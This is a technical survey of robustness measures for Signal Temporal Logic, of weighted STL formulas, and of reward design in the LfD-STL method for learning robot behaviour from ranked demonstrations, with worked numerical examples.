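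Engineers introduced the **smooth minimum** because gradient-based optimisers work badly with the corners of the true minimum. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) shows that a score of this kind approaches the exact robustness as its parameters grow. For "always" over n readings, the smooth score with parameter k can fall below the true minimum by up to ln(n)/k. With 1,000 readings and k = 10, that is 0.69, so a steady margin of 0.5 m scores −0.19 even without noise.

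Noise then lowers the score by only another 0.05, compared with 0.32 for the true minimum. The smooth minimum is therefore steadier under noise but even more sensitive to the length of the recording, so it needs recordings with equal numbers of readings. Raising k to 100 shrinks the length effect to 0.07, but noise then affects the measure about as much as it affects the true minimum. Surplus clearance adds little to the smooth minimum. Widening the second robot's berth from 0.2 to 5 m adds 0.07, which is the most that any widening could add.

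*Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) points out that one common combination of smooth minimum and smooth maximum can give the score the wrong sign when its parameters are finite. A signal that violates the specification can score positive, and one that satisfies it can score negative.

**Arithmetic-geometric mean.** *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) uses two formulas to keep the score's sign correct. If every margin is positive, the score for "and" or "always" is the one in the table. Otherwise, it is the average of all the margins, with positive ones counted as zero. The rules for "or" and "eventually" mirror these, so a successful "eventually" gets the average of all its margins, with negative ones counted as zero.

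They want a larger margin at any moment or in any subformula to raise the score. On their normalised scale, where no margin exceeds 1, the pair (0.2, 1) scores 0.55 and the pair (0.2, 0.2) scores 0.2. They describe the first pair as stronger satisfaction. Stronger satisfaction in this sense is a reasonable goal for a controller, but a demonstrator may not share it.

The score for "eventually" also rises when the robot stays in the goal region longer. In the five-step demonstration, the robot is in the goal region only at the last step, with a margin of 0.1, so the goal requirement scores 0.1/5 = 0.02. If the robot stays there for five more steps and the time window grows to match, the score triples to 0.06. In the 2019 paper, "eventually" means satisfying the requirement as early and for as long as possible. In their 2020 paper, though, Mehdipour and colleagues note that average-based scores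 are the same for an early success and an equally large late one.

This mean hardly reacts to noise unless a margin crosses zero, where it jumps. The margins (0.001, 5) score 1.45, while (−0.001, 5) score −0.0005, so an error of 2 mm can reduce the score from 1.45 to just below zero. For conjunctions, a perturbation smaller than the score can change satisfaction, although Mehdipour and colleagues treat the score as a margin within which none can. Even on their scale, (0.001, 1) scores 0.41, but an error of 0.002 would break the requirement.

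They did find an advantage under disturbance. They planned paths through two regions and added Gaussian noise to the controls in 100 simulations. Plans that maximised a smooth approximation of robustness failed 58% of the time, compared with 41% for plans that maximised the new score. The new plans kept the robot in each region for longer, so they could tolerate more disturbance. The test shows that the score produces plans that are more robust to disturbance, but not that it ranks noisy recordings more reliably.

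**Generalised means.** In 2025 the same three researchers published a family of power means that includes many earlier measures as special cases. The geometric mean in the table is one of its settings. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026) points out that if a planner requires this score to reach a given margin, the exact robustness must be positive but may fall short of that margin. For example, margins of 0.05 m and 5 m have a geometric mean of 0.5 m, even though one obstacle is only 5 cm beyond the limit.

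The paper's alternative measure depends only on values within a chosen threshold of the minimum or maximum, and it never exceeds the exact robustness. If the threshold is small and the margin at one obstacle is 0.2 m, a 5 m margin at the other has no effect on the score.

*Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019) introduced a cumulative robustness for finding controllers by gradient ascent. The simplest way to accumulate margins is to add the positive ones over time. Noise partly cancels in this sum, but the sum grows with every extra moment of positive margin and doubles when the recording rate doubles. Dividing by the number of readings removes the dependence on the rate. However, an average of all margins can be positive for a failed demonstration. For example, margins of −0.1 and 0.9 average 0.4.

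Averaging robustness over runs has a similar flaw. Nine runs at −0.1 and one at 2.0 have a mean robustness of 0.11, though nine of the ten fail. For this reason, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) trains controllers to maximise the probability of satisfaction instead of expected robustness, and uses robustness mainly to evaluate them.

A "duration-severity" score from 2025, which Halder and colleagues include in their comparison, equals the ordinary minimum when "always" holds, so larger margins at other moments don't raise it. When "always" fails, the score is the average violation, with satisfied moments counted as zero. Averaging makes the score of a failure less sensitive to noise, but it also makes short failures count for less. Over 1,000 readings, a steady margin of 0.2 m with noise of 0.1 m scores about −0.001, because a few readings dip below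 zero. A recording of the same length with a single reading one metre beyond the limit also scores −0.001.

### Which properties can hold together

In *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) examine how good a replacement for the minimum could be. They want the score to have the right sign (soundness), to equal the margins' common value when all margins are equal (idempotence), and not to depend on the order of the margins. It should also vary smoothly, lie between the smallest and largest margins, and scale in proportion to the margins. When all margins are equal, raising any one of them should raise the score. They call this property shadow-lifting, because "shadowing" is their word for masking.

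A score that combines two margins cannot be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. If one margin is 0 and the other is positive, a sound and continuous score must be 0, because the score changes sign there. The score is therefore 0 along both positive axes. If it were smooth at the origin, its slope along the diagonal there would also be 0, but idempotence requires (ε, ε) to score ε, which is a slope of 1.

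*Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (2024) presents a measure with continuous first derivatives. This theorem implies that such a measure must lack either soundness or idempotence.

Varnai and Dimarogonas therefore require smoothness only where a single margin is the smallest. All the properties can then hold together, but only if raising a margin sometimes lowers the score, as it does in their own measure. With the first margin at 0.2 and ν = 3, the score rises to about 0.22 as the second margin grows from 0.2 to 0.29, then falls back towards 0.2 as the second margin grows further. They designed the measure to speed up learning, but this behaviour also means that exaggerating a margin adds practically nothing to the score. Under noise, the measure falls between the minimum and the averages.

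Another drawback of shadow-lifting is that the score depends on how a conjunction is bracketed, even though the requirements and the motion stay the same. Under the arithmetic-geometric mean, the margins 0.2, 0.2 and 5 score 1.05 as a single conjunction. Combining the first two before adding the third gives 1.68, and combining the last two first gives 0.79.

In Varnai and Dimarogonas's experiment, a simulated robot learned to visit two regions every four seconds, with 25 runs for each measure and each level of guidance. The robot satisfied the task 20–25% faster with the new measure than with the minimum. Without guidance, however, 84% of runs with the minimum found a feasible solution, compared with 60% for the new measure and 48% for the arithmetic-geometric mean. With weak guidance, the figures were 100%, 100% and 28%, respectively. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that the arithmetic-geometric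 mean rewards large margins too much.

Halder and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about averages after comparing eleven measures. On 21 hand-made trajectories around the broken-down vehicle, the power mean gave different scores to manoeuvres that the minimum scored equally. But when one requirement fails by 100 and another succeeds by 0.1, the power mean with exponent 1 gives −50, which halves the apparent violation. They prefer to combine the size and duration of a violation within each predicate and to keep the ordinary minimum at higher levels of the formula. Their planner also ignores positive scores, so it gains nothing from satisfying a requirement by a wider margin. They compared computing times across 1,750 traffic scenarios, but not the quality of the resulting trajectories, which they say depends heavily on parameters and specifications.

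The steadiest measures in the table also give the most credit for surplus, because noise cancels only if many readings influence the score, and a reading that influences the score can also raise it. Capping each margin before averaging weakens this link. With a cap of 0.3 m, the second robot's average falls from 2.6 to 0.25.

### Adding metres to seconds

Taking a minimum compares margins and taking an average adds them, so the margins must share a scale. Mehdipour and colleagues give the example of a robot whose position must exceed 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 and whose battery level must exceed 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. At position 6, the robustness is 1 whether the battery is at 31 or at 100. Dividing each margin by the range of its variable gives 0.1 for the position and 0.01 for a battery level of 31, so the battery now determines the score.

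Scaling by range assumes that the full range of each quantity matters equally. The result also depends on where the bounds come from. A surplus of 0.5 m is 17% of the range in a room where clearance can reach 3 m, but under 2% in a yard where it can reach 30 m. Bounds taken from the data are worse, because one unusually large margin lowers the scores of all the other demonstrations. Dividing margins of 0.1, 0.3 and 2.0 m by the largest gives 0.05, 0.15 and 1. Without the 2.0 m margin, the first two would be 0.33 and 1.

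The other common choice is tanh(x/s), where s sets the margin beyond which any surplus counts for little. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations*, add up weighted robustness scores, one per requirement, after normalising them with tanh or a piecewise linear function. The choice can determine whether a failed demonstration scores higher than a successful one. Suppose the weights are equal and one demonstration clears the obstacle by 0.9 m more than required but misses the goal region by 0.5 m. Its raw margins add up to 0.4 m, more than the 0.3 m of the original five-step demonstration, which satisfies both requirements. With tanh and s = 1 m, the sums are 0.25 and 0.30, so the successful demonstration scores higher. With s = 1 km, tanh is almost a straight line over these distances, and the failed demonstration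 scores higher again.

Choosing a separate s for metres, seconds and metres per second means judging how much surplus in one unit is equivalent to a given surplus in another. Tanh also can't undo the bias from noise, because it preserves the order of the scores. The demonstration that scored 0.25 still ranks above the one that scored 0.18.

Normalisation also affects which scores count as tied. Puranic and colleagues treat two requirements as equally well satisfied if their scores differ by less than a threshold, which they tune to the normalisation. With tanh, s = 1 m and a threshold of 0.05, margins of 2 and 3 m are tied, but margins of 0.1 and 0.2 m are not. Small errors therefore matter less when margins are large than when they are close to zero.

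Halder and colleagues avoid adding quantities with different units by sorting each violation into bands of severity. Speed limit violations of 0.5 km/h and 1 km/h may fall into the same band, while one of 10 km/h falls into a higher band. Noise has no effect if the violation stays within its band, but a small error near the edge can move it into the next one. They had to set the upper limits of the bands by hand because their predicates measure different quantities, such as distance, speed and comfort, and they leave automatic normalisation to future work.

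## What weights on subformulas can and cannot express

Measuring clearance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its margin by 100. Weighted STL gives a designer, or a learning algorithm, direct control over such multipliers. Mehdipour and colleagues introduced it with a positive weight for each part of an "and" or an "or", and for each moment in the time window of an "always" or an "eventually". The simplest scoring rule, which Karagulle and colleagues use in their work on driving preferences, multiplies each part's score by its weight before taking the minimum or maximum:

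| Formula | Weighted score |
|---|---|
| φ₁ and φ₂ | min(w₁·r₁, w₂·r₂) |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | max(w₁·r₁, w₂·r₂) |
| always[a,b] φ | minimum of w(t)·r(t) over the window |
| eventually[a,b] φ | maximum of w(t)·r(t) over the window |

Here r is the weighted score of each part. Predicates and "not" carry no weights. If every weight is 1, the result is ordinary robustness. The five-step demonstration has an obstacle margin of 0.2 and a goal margin of 0.1, so the goal margin determines its score. If the goal's weight rises to 3, the score becomes min(0.2, 0.3) = 0.2, and the obstacle margin determines it instead.

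### Importance and priority

Mehdipour and colleagues use weights to express importance among the parts of an "and", which must all hold, and priority among the parts of an "or", which are alternatives. In one of their examples, two signals each satisfy a different alternative with a margin of 0.5. The signal that satisfies the alternative with priority 10 scores 0.45, and the one that satisfies the alternative with priority 1 scores 0.045.

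Weights over time can express a preference for early success. Three example signals all score 0.375 under the unweighted arithmetic-geometric mean. With weights that shrink tenfold at each step, their scores become 0.005, 0.945 and 0.090.

Their own rule for "and" is more elaborate than the one in the table. They divide each weight by the sum of the weights, which gives a share p. They then multiply a violated part by p but a satisfied part by 1 − p. The two rules agree about violations and disagree about satisfaction, as an example with weights 4 and 2 shows:

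| Both margins | Original rule | Plain multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −0.167, from the part with weight 4 | −1.0, from the part with weight 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.083, from the part with weight 4 | 0.5, from the part with weight 2 |

Multiplying a satisfied subformula's robustness by a large weight increases it, so it is less likely to be the minimum. *Neural Network for Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Yan and Julius, 2021) defines another score, in which larger weights are meant to give a subformula more influence.

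The difference affects what learned weights mean. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) uses plain multiplication to rank Formula 1 drivers by a formula about starting position, lap times, pit stops, laps completed and the gap to the car in front. The paper reports that starting position was the most important part when cars that didn't start or finish were excluded, and lap times when they were included. But with this weighting, a small weight makes a requirement more likely to determine the score of a car that meets every requirement, so reading large weights as importance could put the requirements in the wrong order.

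### Weights cannot change the sign

Positive weights never change whether a score is positive or negative. We can prove this by induction on the formula. Predicates have no weights, so their scores stay the same. Multiplying a part's score by a positive number keeps its sign. A minimum is positive only if every part is positive, and a maximum is positive if at least one part is, whatever the weights. "Not" reverses the sign of both the weighted and unweighted scores. The two scores therefore have the same sign for the whole formula, so a violating trajectory can never score higher than a satisfying one.

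This safeguard matters when the weights are learned from people's choices. Karagulle and colleagues trained two standard preference learners on one participant's choices between lawful approaches to a stop sign. On 100 new pairs, each with one lawful and one unlawful approach, the learners ranked the lawful one higher only 40% and 31% of the time. The weighted formula ranked it higher every time, as the proof guarantees. Adding 50 lawful-unlawful pairs to the training data raised the two learners' rates to 87% and 100%, but neither is guaranteed to rank new pairs correctly.

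The same property limits what a learner can correct. Four of the six recordings imagined at the start satisfy the task and two violate it. Weights can at most reorder the recordings within each group, which allows 4! · 2! = 48 of the 720 possible rankings. If the threshold of 0.5 m is slightly too strict and a good demonstrator passes at 0.49 m, no choice of weights will rank that recording above a successful one with a clearance of 2.5 m.

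Weights also can't change a score of exactly 0. The stop-sign rule requires a speed of 0, which STL expresses as "v ≥ 0 and −v ≥ 0". A perfect stop scores 0 on this part, so no lawful approach can score above 0, and weights can't distinguish between lawful approaches. Karagulle and colleagues replace the equality with a signal that is +∞ when the car has stopped and −∞ when it hasn't, so the other requirements determine the score once the car has stopped.

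Weights are useful for ranking violations. Ordinary robustness ranks the incomplete variant of the five-step demonstration (−0.5) below the unsafe one (−0.1). With plain multiplication, this order reverses when the obstacle's weight is more than five times the goal's.

### Weighted minimum and weighted sum

The weighted sum in the LfD-STL framework has no such sign guarantee. Puranic and colleagues state that good demonstrations always get higher rewards than bad ones, but the sum alone doesn't ensure this, because ample clearance can make up for narrowly missing the goal whatever the weights.

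A weighted minimum, like the ordinary one, depends on a single predicate at a single moment, so many weights have no effect. In the five-step demonstration, if the goal's weight is 1, any obstacle weight of at least 0.5 gives the same score. If the task is to visit region A or region B and the robot visits only A, the weight on B also cannot affect that demonstration's score. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay remove such parts of the formula before they search for weights.

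In a weighted sum, every requirement affects the score, though each requirement's own margin may still come from a single moment. The two scores can therefore support different conclusions from the same choice. Suppose a person chooses trajectory Q, with obstacle and goal margins of 0.2 each, over trajectory P, with an obstacle margin of 0.9 and a goal margin of 0.1.

| Score | What the choice implies |
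|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The goal's weight is more than 7 times the obstacle's |
| Weighted minimum, plain multiplication | The goal's weight is less than 2 times the obstacle's |
| Weighted minimum, original rule | The goal's weight is more than half the obstacle's |

The first and third results both imply that the goal matters to this person, but the first implies something much stronger. The second result goes in the opposite numerical direction because a lower weight makes a satisfied requirement more influential.

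Demonstrations provide less information about the weights when they are not paired with rejected alternatives. One objective that Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay propose maximises the total weighted robustness of the demonstrations, with every weight kept within a fixed range. For demonstrations that satisfy the formula, raising a weight never lowers this total, so setting all the weights to the upper limit is always optimal, whatever else the demonstrators did.

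Requiring the weights to add up to one gives a more informative answer, but one that depends on the score. In the exaggerated variant, the obstacle margin is 0.9 and the goal margin is 0.1. The weighted sum again puts all the weight on the largest margin, which is the obstacle's. The weighted minimum is highest when the two weighted margins are equal, which gives the obstacle a weight of 0.1 and the goal a weight of 0.9.

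A planner that maximises min(0.1 · obstacle margin, 0.9 · goal margin) tries to keep the obstacle margin nine times as large as the goal margin, so the small weight doesn't make the robot ignore the obstacle. The goal margin cannot exceed 0.2 m, so an obstacle margin above 1.8 m brings no further benefit. Both learners pass the exaggeration on to the robot, but the weighted sum puts no such limit on it.

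A weighted minimum can also rank a compromise first when no weighted sum can. Suppose three trajectories pass two obstacles with margins of (1.0, 0.1), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.1, 1.0). With equal weights, the minimum ranks the balanced trajectory first. For a weighted sum to do so, each weight would have to be more than twice the other, which is impossible.

*Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) notes that weighted sums reach only the convex part of the trade-off front, which is the set of solutions that cannot be improved on every objective at once. A weighted maximum of losses, which is a weighted minimum of margins with the sign flipped, can reach the whole front. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) adds that weighted sums tend to pick extreme solutions. A learner that uses a weighted sum may therefore be unable to represent a demonstrator who deliberately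 balances two risks.

For both scores, multiplying all the requirement weights by the same positive number multiplies every trajectory's score by that number, so no ranking changes. In the Boltzmann model, doubling these weights has the same effect as doubling β, so the scale of the weights and β can't be determined separately from demonstrations. Karagulle and colleagues use this to restrict their search to weights between 0 and 1.

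In a nested formula, scaling every weight by the same factor can change how trajectories rank. Doubling every weight in "x ≥ 0 and always y ≥ 0" doubles the first part but quadruples the second, because y passes through two weighted operators. Suppose one trajectory has margins of 0.30 for x and 0.20 for y, and another has 0.25 for both. The second ranks higher when all weights are 1, by 0.25 to 0.20, but the first ranks higher when all weights are 2, by 0.6 to 0.5. To leave every ranking unchanged, we have to scale the product of the weights on each path by the same factor, for instance by scaling only the weights of the outermost operator.

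### When one trajectory has the larger margin everywhere

Positive weights cannot rank one trajectory below another if the first has at least as large a margin at every predicate and every moment. This is the most important limit for learning from exaggerated demonstrations. It holds because every "not" can be moved down to the predicates, so that "not (c ≥ 2)" becomes a predicate with the value 2 − c. The remaining steps only multiply by positive numbers and take minimums and maximums, so the result cannot decrease if none of the inputs does.

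A weighted sum has the same property when its weights aren't negative. Puranic and colleagues, who use performance graphs to infer priorities from demonstrations, prove that their method preserves this ordering. They present this as a guarantee, which is useful if more margin is always at least as good. If a person wants moderate clearance, however, the method is certain to produce the wrong ordering.

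Suppose a formula requires reaching a goal while staying at least 0.5 m from an obstacle. Two trajectories reach the goal equally well, but one passes the obstacle at 0.7 m and the other at 1.9 m, with the second at least as far away as the first at every moment. A person who finds 1.9 m excessive will prefer the first. With a weighted minimum, the learner can at best score the two equally, by choosing weights that make the goal determine both scores. If the second trajectory takes longer because of its wide swing and the formula includes a deadline, the first has a larger margin on time, and weights can then express the preference.

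Without such a side effect, the formula needs an upper bound. "Always stay within 3 m of the obstacle" would be too strict if the robot starts further away. "Eventually come within 3 m" constrains only the closest approach. The table gives the combined score of the lower and upper bounds, without the goal, using plain multiplication.

| Closest approach | No upper bound | Upper bound 1.1 m, equal weights | Upper bound 3 m, equal weights | Upper bound 3 m, weight 11.5 on the lower bound |
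|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.15 |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.9 m | 1.4 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2.5 m | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The tight bound of 1.1 m ranks 0.7 m ahead of 1.9 m, but it makes the wide swing a violation and ranks it below the unsafe pass at 0.4 m. The loose bound of 3 m keeps the wide swing acceptable, but with equal weights the best clearance is 1.75 m. Only the last column ranks all four sensibly, with a peak at exactly 0.7 m. The weights can move the peak only because someone has written an upper bound into the formula.

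If a person considers 0.7 m and 1.9 m equally good, capping the score is enough. Adding the constant predicate "0.2 ≥ 0" to the conjunction caps the score at 0.2. The predicate is always true, so it doesn't change which trajectories satisfy the formula.

### How many rankings a formula can produce

Some rankings may be impossible to produce with any choice of weights, even when no trajectory has the larger margin everywhere. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) study this question for plain multiplication in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*. They call a formula rank-realizable on a set of trajectories if, for every possible ranking without ties, some choice of weights produces it. A formula's rank-capacity is the size of the largest set on which it is rank-realizable.

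Their first example is the formula "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0", with four signals whose (x, y) values are (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). The score is min(w₁x, w₂y), so the ranking depends only on the ratio of the two weights. As this ratio rises, each pair of signals swaps order at most once. Four signals form six pairs, so the weights can produce at most seven of the 24 possible rankings.

Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues list seven rankings for this example, but their numbers give six, because two pairs of signals both change places when the weights are equal. Changing the last signal to (1/7, 8) separates the two changes and gives seven. By the same argument, this formula can produce only four of the six rankings of three signals, so its rank-capacity is 2.

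Writing the formula twice, as "φ or φ", gives it more weights without changing its true-or-false meaning. Let the first copy have weights 8a on x and b/2 on y, and the second c/2 on x and 8d on y, with a, b, c and d all between 1/4 and 1. The four signals then score d, c, b and a. Each score can be set independently, so all 24 rankings are possible.

If φ is "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0", rewriting it as "φ and φ" doesn't let the weights express anything more, because a minimum of two weighted minimums of x and y is another weighted minimum of x and y. For "x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0", repeating the formula with "or" leaves the lower bound that Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues computed for its capacity at 2, while repeating it with "and" raises the bound to 4. The structure of the formula matters as well as the number of weights.

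Repeating a subformula cannot overcome the limit on larger margins, because "φ or φ" still contains only minimums, maximums and positive weights. Repetition also makes the weights harder to interpret, since neither weight measures a requirement's importance when the requirement appears twice with different weights.

A good fit is also weaker evidence when the formula is more flexible. A formula that can produce every ranking of the demonstrations will fit a person's ranking even if that person never considered the margins, so new data are a better test. When Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay left lap times out of their Formula 1 formula and included cars that didn't start or finish, it ordered 90.2% of driver pairs correctly in the races used for training, but only 64.7% in the 2025 race. With lap times included, it ordered 85.3% correctly in both.

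Checking every ranking quickly becomes impractical, since 12 trajectories can be ranked in about 479 million ways. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues instead look for weights that give every trajectory a score of 1, with a different predicate or moment determining each score. If such weights exist, a small change to the weight on one of these predicates or moments changes one trajectory's score and leaves the others at 1, so every ranking is possible.

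They applied this test to a robot that had to visit one of two regions within 10 seconds and reach a third within the next 10, while avoiding an unsafe area and staying within bounds. All 12 trajectories satisfied the task, but the test failed. For the same formula, they found a rank-capacity of at least 45, the largest number their solver could handle within an hour.

These results are compatible because rank-capacity requires only that some set of 45 signals be rank-realizable. The solver can choose any signals, including ones the robot could not produce. The 12 trajectories were all motions of one robot, and several were very similar.

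The failed test also does not prove that some ranking of the 12 is unreachable. The test looks for a single choice of weights from which a small change can produce any ranking. Different rankings might instead need very different weights, with different predicates determining the scores each time. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues say that their test cannot distinguish this case from one where some ranking is impossible, and that finding efficient tests to rule rankings out remains an open problem.

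A partial check takes little computation, however. If one of the 12 trajectories has a margin at least as large as another's for every predicate at every moment, then no choice of weights can rank the first below the second, and the formula is not rank-realizable on that set.

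## Simulation experiments that rank demonstrations by robustness

In the first version of LfD-STL, which Puranic and colleagues presented in November 2020, a designer sets the weights by drawing a graph of the requirements. The method does not learn them from anyone's choices. It converts weighted margins into a reward for each state, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the robot on that reward. Puranic's doctoral dissertation, *Sample-efficient and robust neurosymbolic learning from demonstrations* (2024), gives the fullest account.

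### From requirements to rewards

The designer writes hard and soft requirements in STL. Hard requirements concern safety, such as avoiding obstacles, and must hold throughout. Soft requirements concern performance, and in the experiments even reaching the goal counts as soft.

Next, the designer draws arrows from higher-priority requirements to lower-priority ones, without creating cycles. A requirement's ancestors are all the requirements from which a path of arrows leads to it. Its initial weight is the total number of requirements minus the number of its ancestors. If avoiding obstacles comes before reaching the goal, and both come before arriving quickly, the initial weights are 3, 2 and 1. A softmax converts these to final weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Each extra ancestor therefore divides a requirement's final weight by about 2.7, regardless of how people behaved in the demonstrations.

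A demonstration's score is the weighted sum of its normalised margins. How the score becomes a reward depends on the kind of demonstration:

- A good demonstration satisfies every requirement. If it has L states, state number l gets l/L times the score, so the reward rises steadily towards the end.
- A bad demonstration violates at least one hard requirement. The states where the violation occurs get the full score, which should be negative, and all its other states get zero.

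An incomplete demonstration that is safe but never reaches the goal fits neither definition, although several of the experiments included one.

Finally, the method ranks the demonstrations by score, with the lowest ranked 1. It multiplies each demonstration's rewards by its rank, adds up the results for each state, and normalises the total.

### One good and one bad demonstration

In an example 5-by-5 grid, the start is at (0, 0), the goal is at (4, 4), one obstacle is at (2, 2), and distance is measured in moves. For such grids, Puranic requires a demonstration to stay at least 1 from the obstacle, eventually come within a distance below 1 of the goal, and arrive as early as the shortest path allows. Two demonstrations both reach the goal in eight moves, the fewest possible. The first follows the edge of the grid and stays at least two moves from the obstacle, while the second goes through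 it. The margins are unscaled here because they are similar in size.

| | Good demonstration | Bad demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance margin (weight 0.665) | 1 | −1 |
| Goal margin (weight 0.245) | 1 | 1 |
| Time margin (weight 0.090) | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 0.91 | −0.42 |
| Rewards before ranking | 0.10 at the start, rising to 0.91 at the goal | −0.42 at the obstacle, 0 elsewhere |
| Rank | 2 | 1 |
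| Rewards after ranking | 0.20 at the start, rising to 1.82 at the goal | −0.42 at the obstacle, 0 elsewhere |

The method uses the bad demonstration to mark the obstacle as a place to avoid, but ignores the other eight states it visits. Those states earn a reward only if a good demonstration also visits them.

Dawson's (2020) popular account, *Showing robots how to drive a car*, describes more than this. In its example, a driver skips a stop sign but brakes in time to avoid a crash, and it reports that the robot would still learn from the braking. Under the reward rule, the braking earns no reward because it happens in a bad demonstration and violates no requirement.

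The rule also depends on bad demonstrations having negative scores, which a weighted sum doesn't guarantee. If the second demonstration had missed the required clearance by only 0.1, its score would be −0.07 + 0.245, or about 0.18. The method would then put a positive reward on the state where the violation occurred. This is unlikely in the grids, where hitting an obstacle always gives a margin of −1, but it could easily happen in a continuous space.

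Ranking also strengthens the preference for large margins. Suppose a third demonstration reaches the goal in eight moves but passes right next to the obstacle. It satisfies every requirement, but its clearance margin is 0, so its score is 0.245. The route along the edge scores 3.7 times as much. With ranks of 2 and 3 for the two good demonstrations, the route along the edge gets 5.6 times the reward at each step, even though the task includes no preference for the wider route.

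### When the worse demonstration gets the smaller penalty

Multiplying scores by rank can penalise a less serious violation more heavily than a worse one. If two bad demonstrations score −1.5 and −1, the worse one has rank 1 and the other has rank 2, so their penalties are −1.5 and −2.

With ranks 1 and 2, this happens whenever the worse score is less than twice as bad as the better one, and with ranks 3 and 4, only when it is less than a third worse. Puranic says that rewards never decrease from bad demonstrations to good ones. That is true when one score is negative and the other positive, but it can fail when both are negative.

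The reversal doesn't matter if the robot can easily avoid both hazards, but it could matter in a narrow passage where the robot has to risk one of them. Ranking the bad demonstrations in the opposite order, so that the worst one gets the largest multiplier, would correct the reversal.

### Adding the margin during training

LfD-STL modifies the reinforcement learning algorithm to end an episode as soon as the robot violates a hard requirement. At every step, it also scores the robot's path so far against the hard requirements and adds the resulting margins to the reward. In 2020, Puranic and colleagues described this addition as potential-based shaping that preserves optimality, but the dissertation says only that it behaves similarly to such shaping.

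Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when an extra reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The extra reward must be the difference between two values of a potential function Φ:

extra reward = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Without further assumptions about the task, extra rewards of other forms may change which behaviour is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that in tasks with an end, the final potential must not depend on the robot's actions and is normally set to zero. The differences in potential then cancel along the path, so the robot can't gain by going round in circles.

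LfD-STL adds the margin without subtracting the previous one. For example, a robot is one step from a goal worth 10, with γ = 0.99 and a clearance margin of 1. The episode ends when the robot reaches the goal. The table shows the total discounted reward for three choices.

| Choice | No extra reward | Margin added at every step | Difference of margins, zero at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the goal now | 10 | 11 | 9 |
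| Wait one step, then enter | 9.9 | 11.89 | 8.9 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | 100 | −1 |

Adding the margin makes waiting forever the best choice, so it changes which behavior is optimal. The difference form lowers every total by 1 and leaves their order unchanged. Adding the margin also encourages detours, because the margin for "always" can never rise as the path grows, and a single close pass therefore lowers the extra reward at every later step.

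*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that a potential may depend on the history of visited states, provided the extra reward is still a difference in potential. The margin's dependence on the robot's whole path is therefore not the obstacle, even though the original theorem uses a potential that depends on the current state.

Puranic also intends the added margin to compensate when a bad demonstration ranks above a good one. This conflicts with the margin's other purpose, because an extra reward that never changes the best behaviour could not correct a mistake in the inferred reward.

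The inferred rewards have the same weakness even without the addition. In the worked example, the last three states of the good demonstration have rewards of 0.71, 0.81 and 0.91 before ranking. A robot in the second-last state gets 0.91 if it enters the goal at once, but about 2.40 if it steps back, returns and then enters. Puranic reports that the trained robots did reach their goals, so presumably some detail of the training prevented this, or the algorithm stopped before it found the higher-reward behaviour.

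Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, do use a discounted difference of margins. Their specifications are temporal behaviour trees, which combine STL formulas with operators for sequences, parallel tasks and alternatives. If Φₜ is the margin after t steps and α is a scale factor, the differences over N steps add up to

α · (γᴺ · Φ_N − Φ₀)

Only the final margin depends on what the robot does. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner want the robot to maximise this margin, so they don't set it to zero. They also penalise each unsafe step, because the margin may stop changing after a safety violation, and the differences would then give the robot no guidance.

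When outcomes are uncertain, their objective is still flawed because it averages robustness over runs. They point out that a policy that usually succeeds by a large margin can therefore outscore one that always succeeds by a small margin.

### Grid worlds, FrozenLake and Mountain Car

The grid worlds ranged from 4 by 4 to 15 by 15 cells, with randomly placed obstacles. A user gave demonstrations by clicking on cells. For a 5-by-5 grid without chance events, Puranic used one good and one bad demonstration from a single user. The 7-by-7 and 10-by-10 grids each had two good demonstrations, one bad and one incomplete. After 3,000 to 10,000 training episodes, the robot's behaviour met the requirements from the given starting point.

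FrozenLake is a standard test in which an agent crosses a frozen grid without falling into holes. For the 4-by-4 version, Puranic trained a reinforcement learning algorithm, Q-learning, with different settings and used four of the resulting runs as demonstrations. The 8-by-8 version used four good demonstrations and one incomplete one. The agent then had to learn on maps where the holes had moved, using rewards from the original map, and it succeeded on all three new 8-by-8 maps. It also explored less than ordinary Q-learning with handwritten rewards.

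The demonstrations can't explain all of this success, because rewards from the old map contain no information about the new holes. The added margin provides that information, since the specification identifies the holes on whichever map the robot is using. The comparison with ordinary Q-learning doesn't show how much the demonstrations contributed, because it changes the rewards and adds the margin at the same time.

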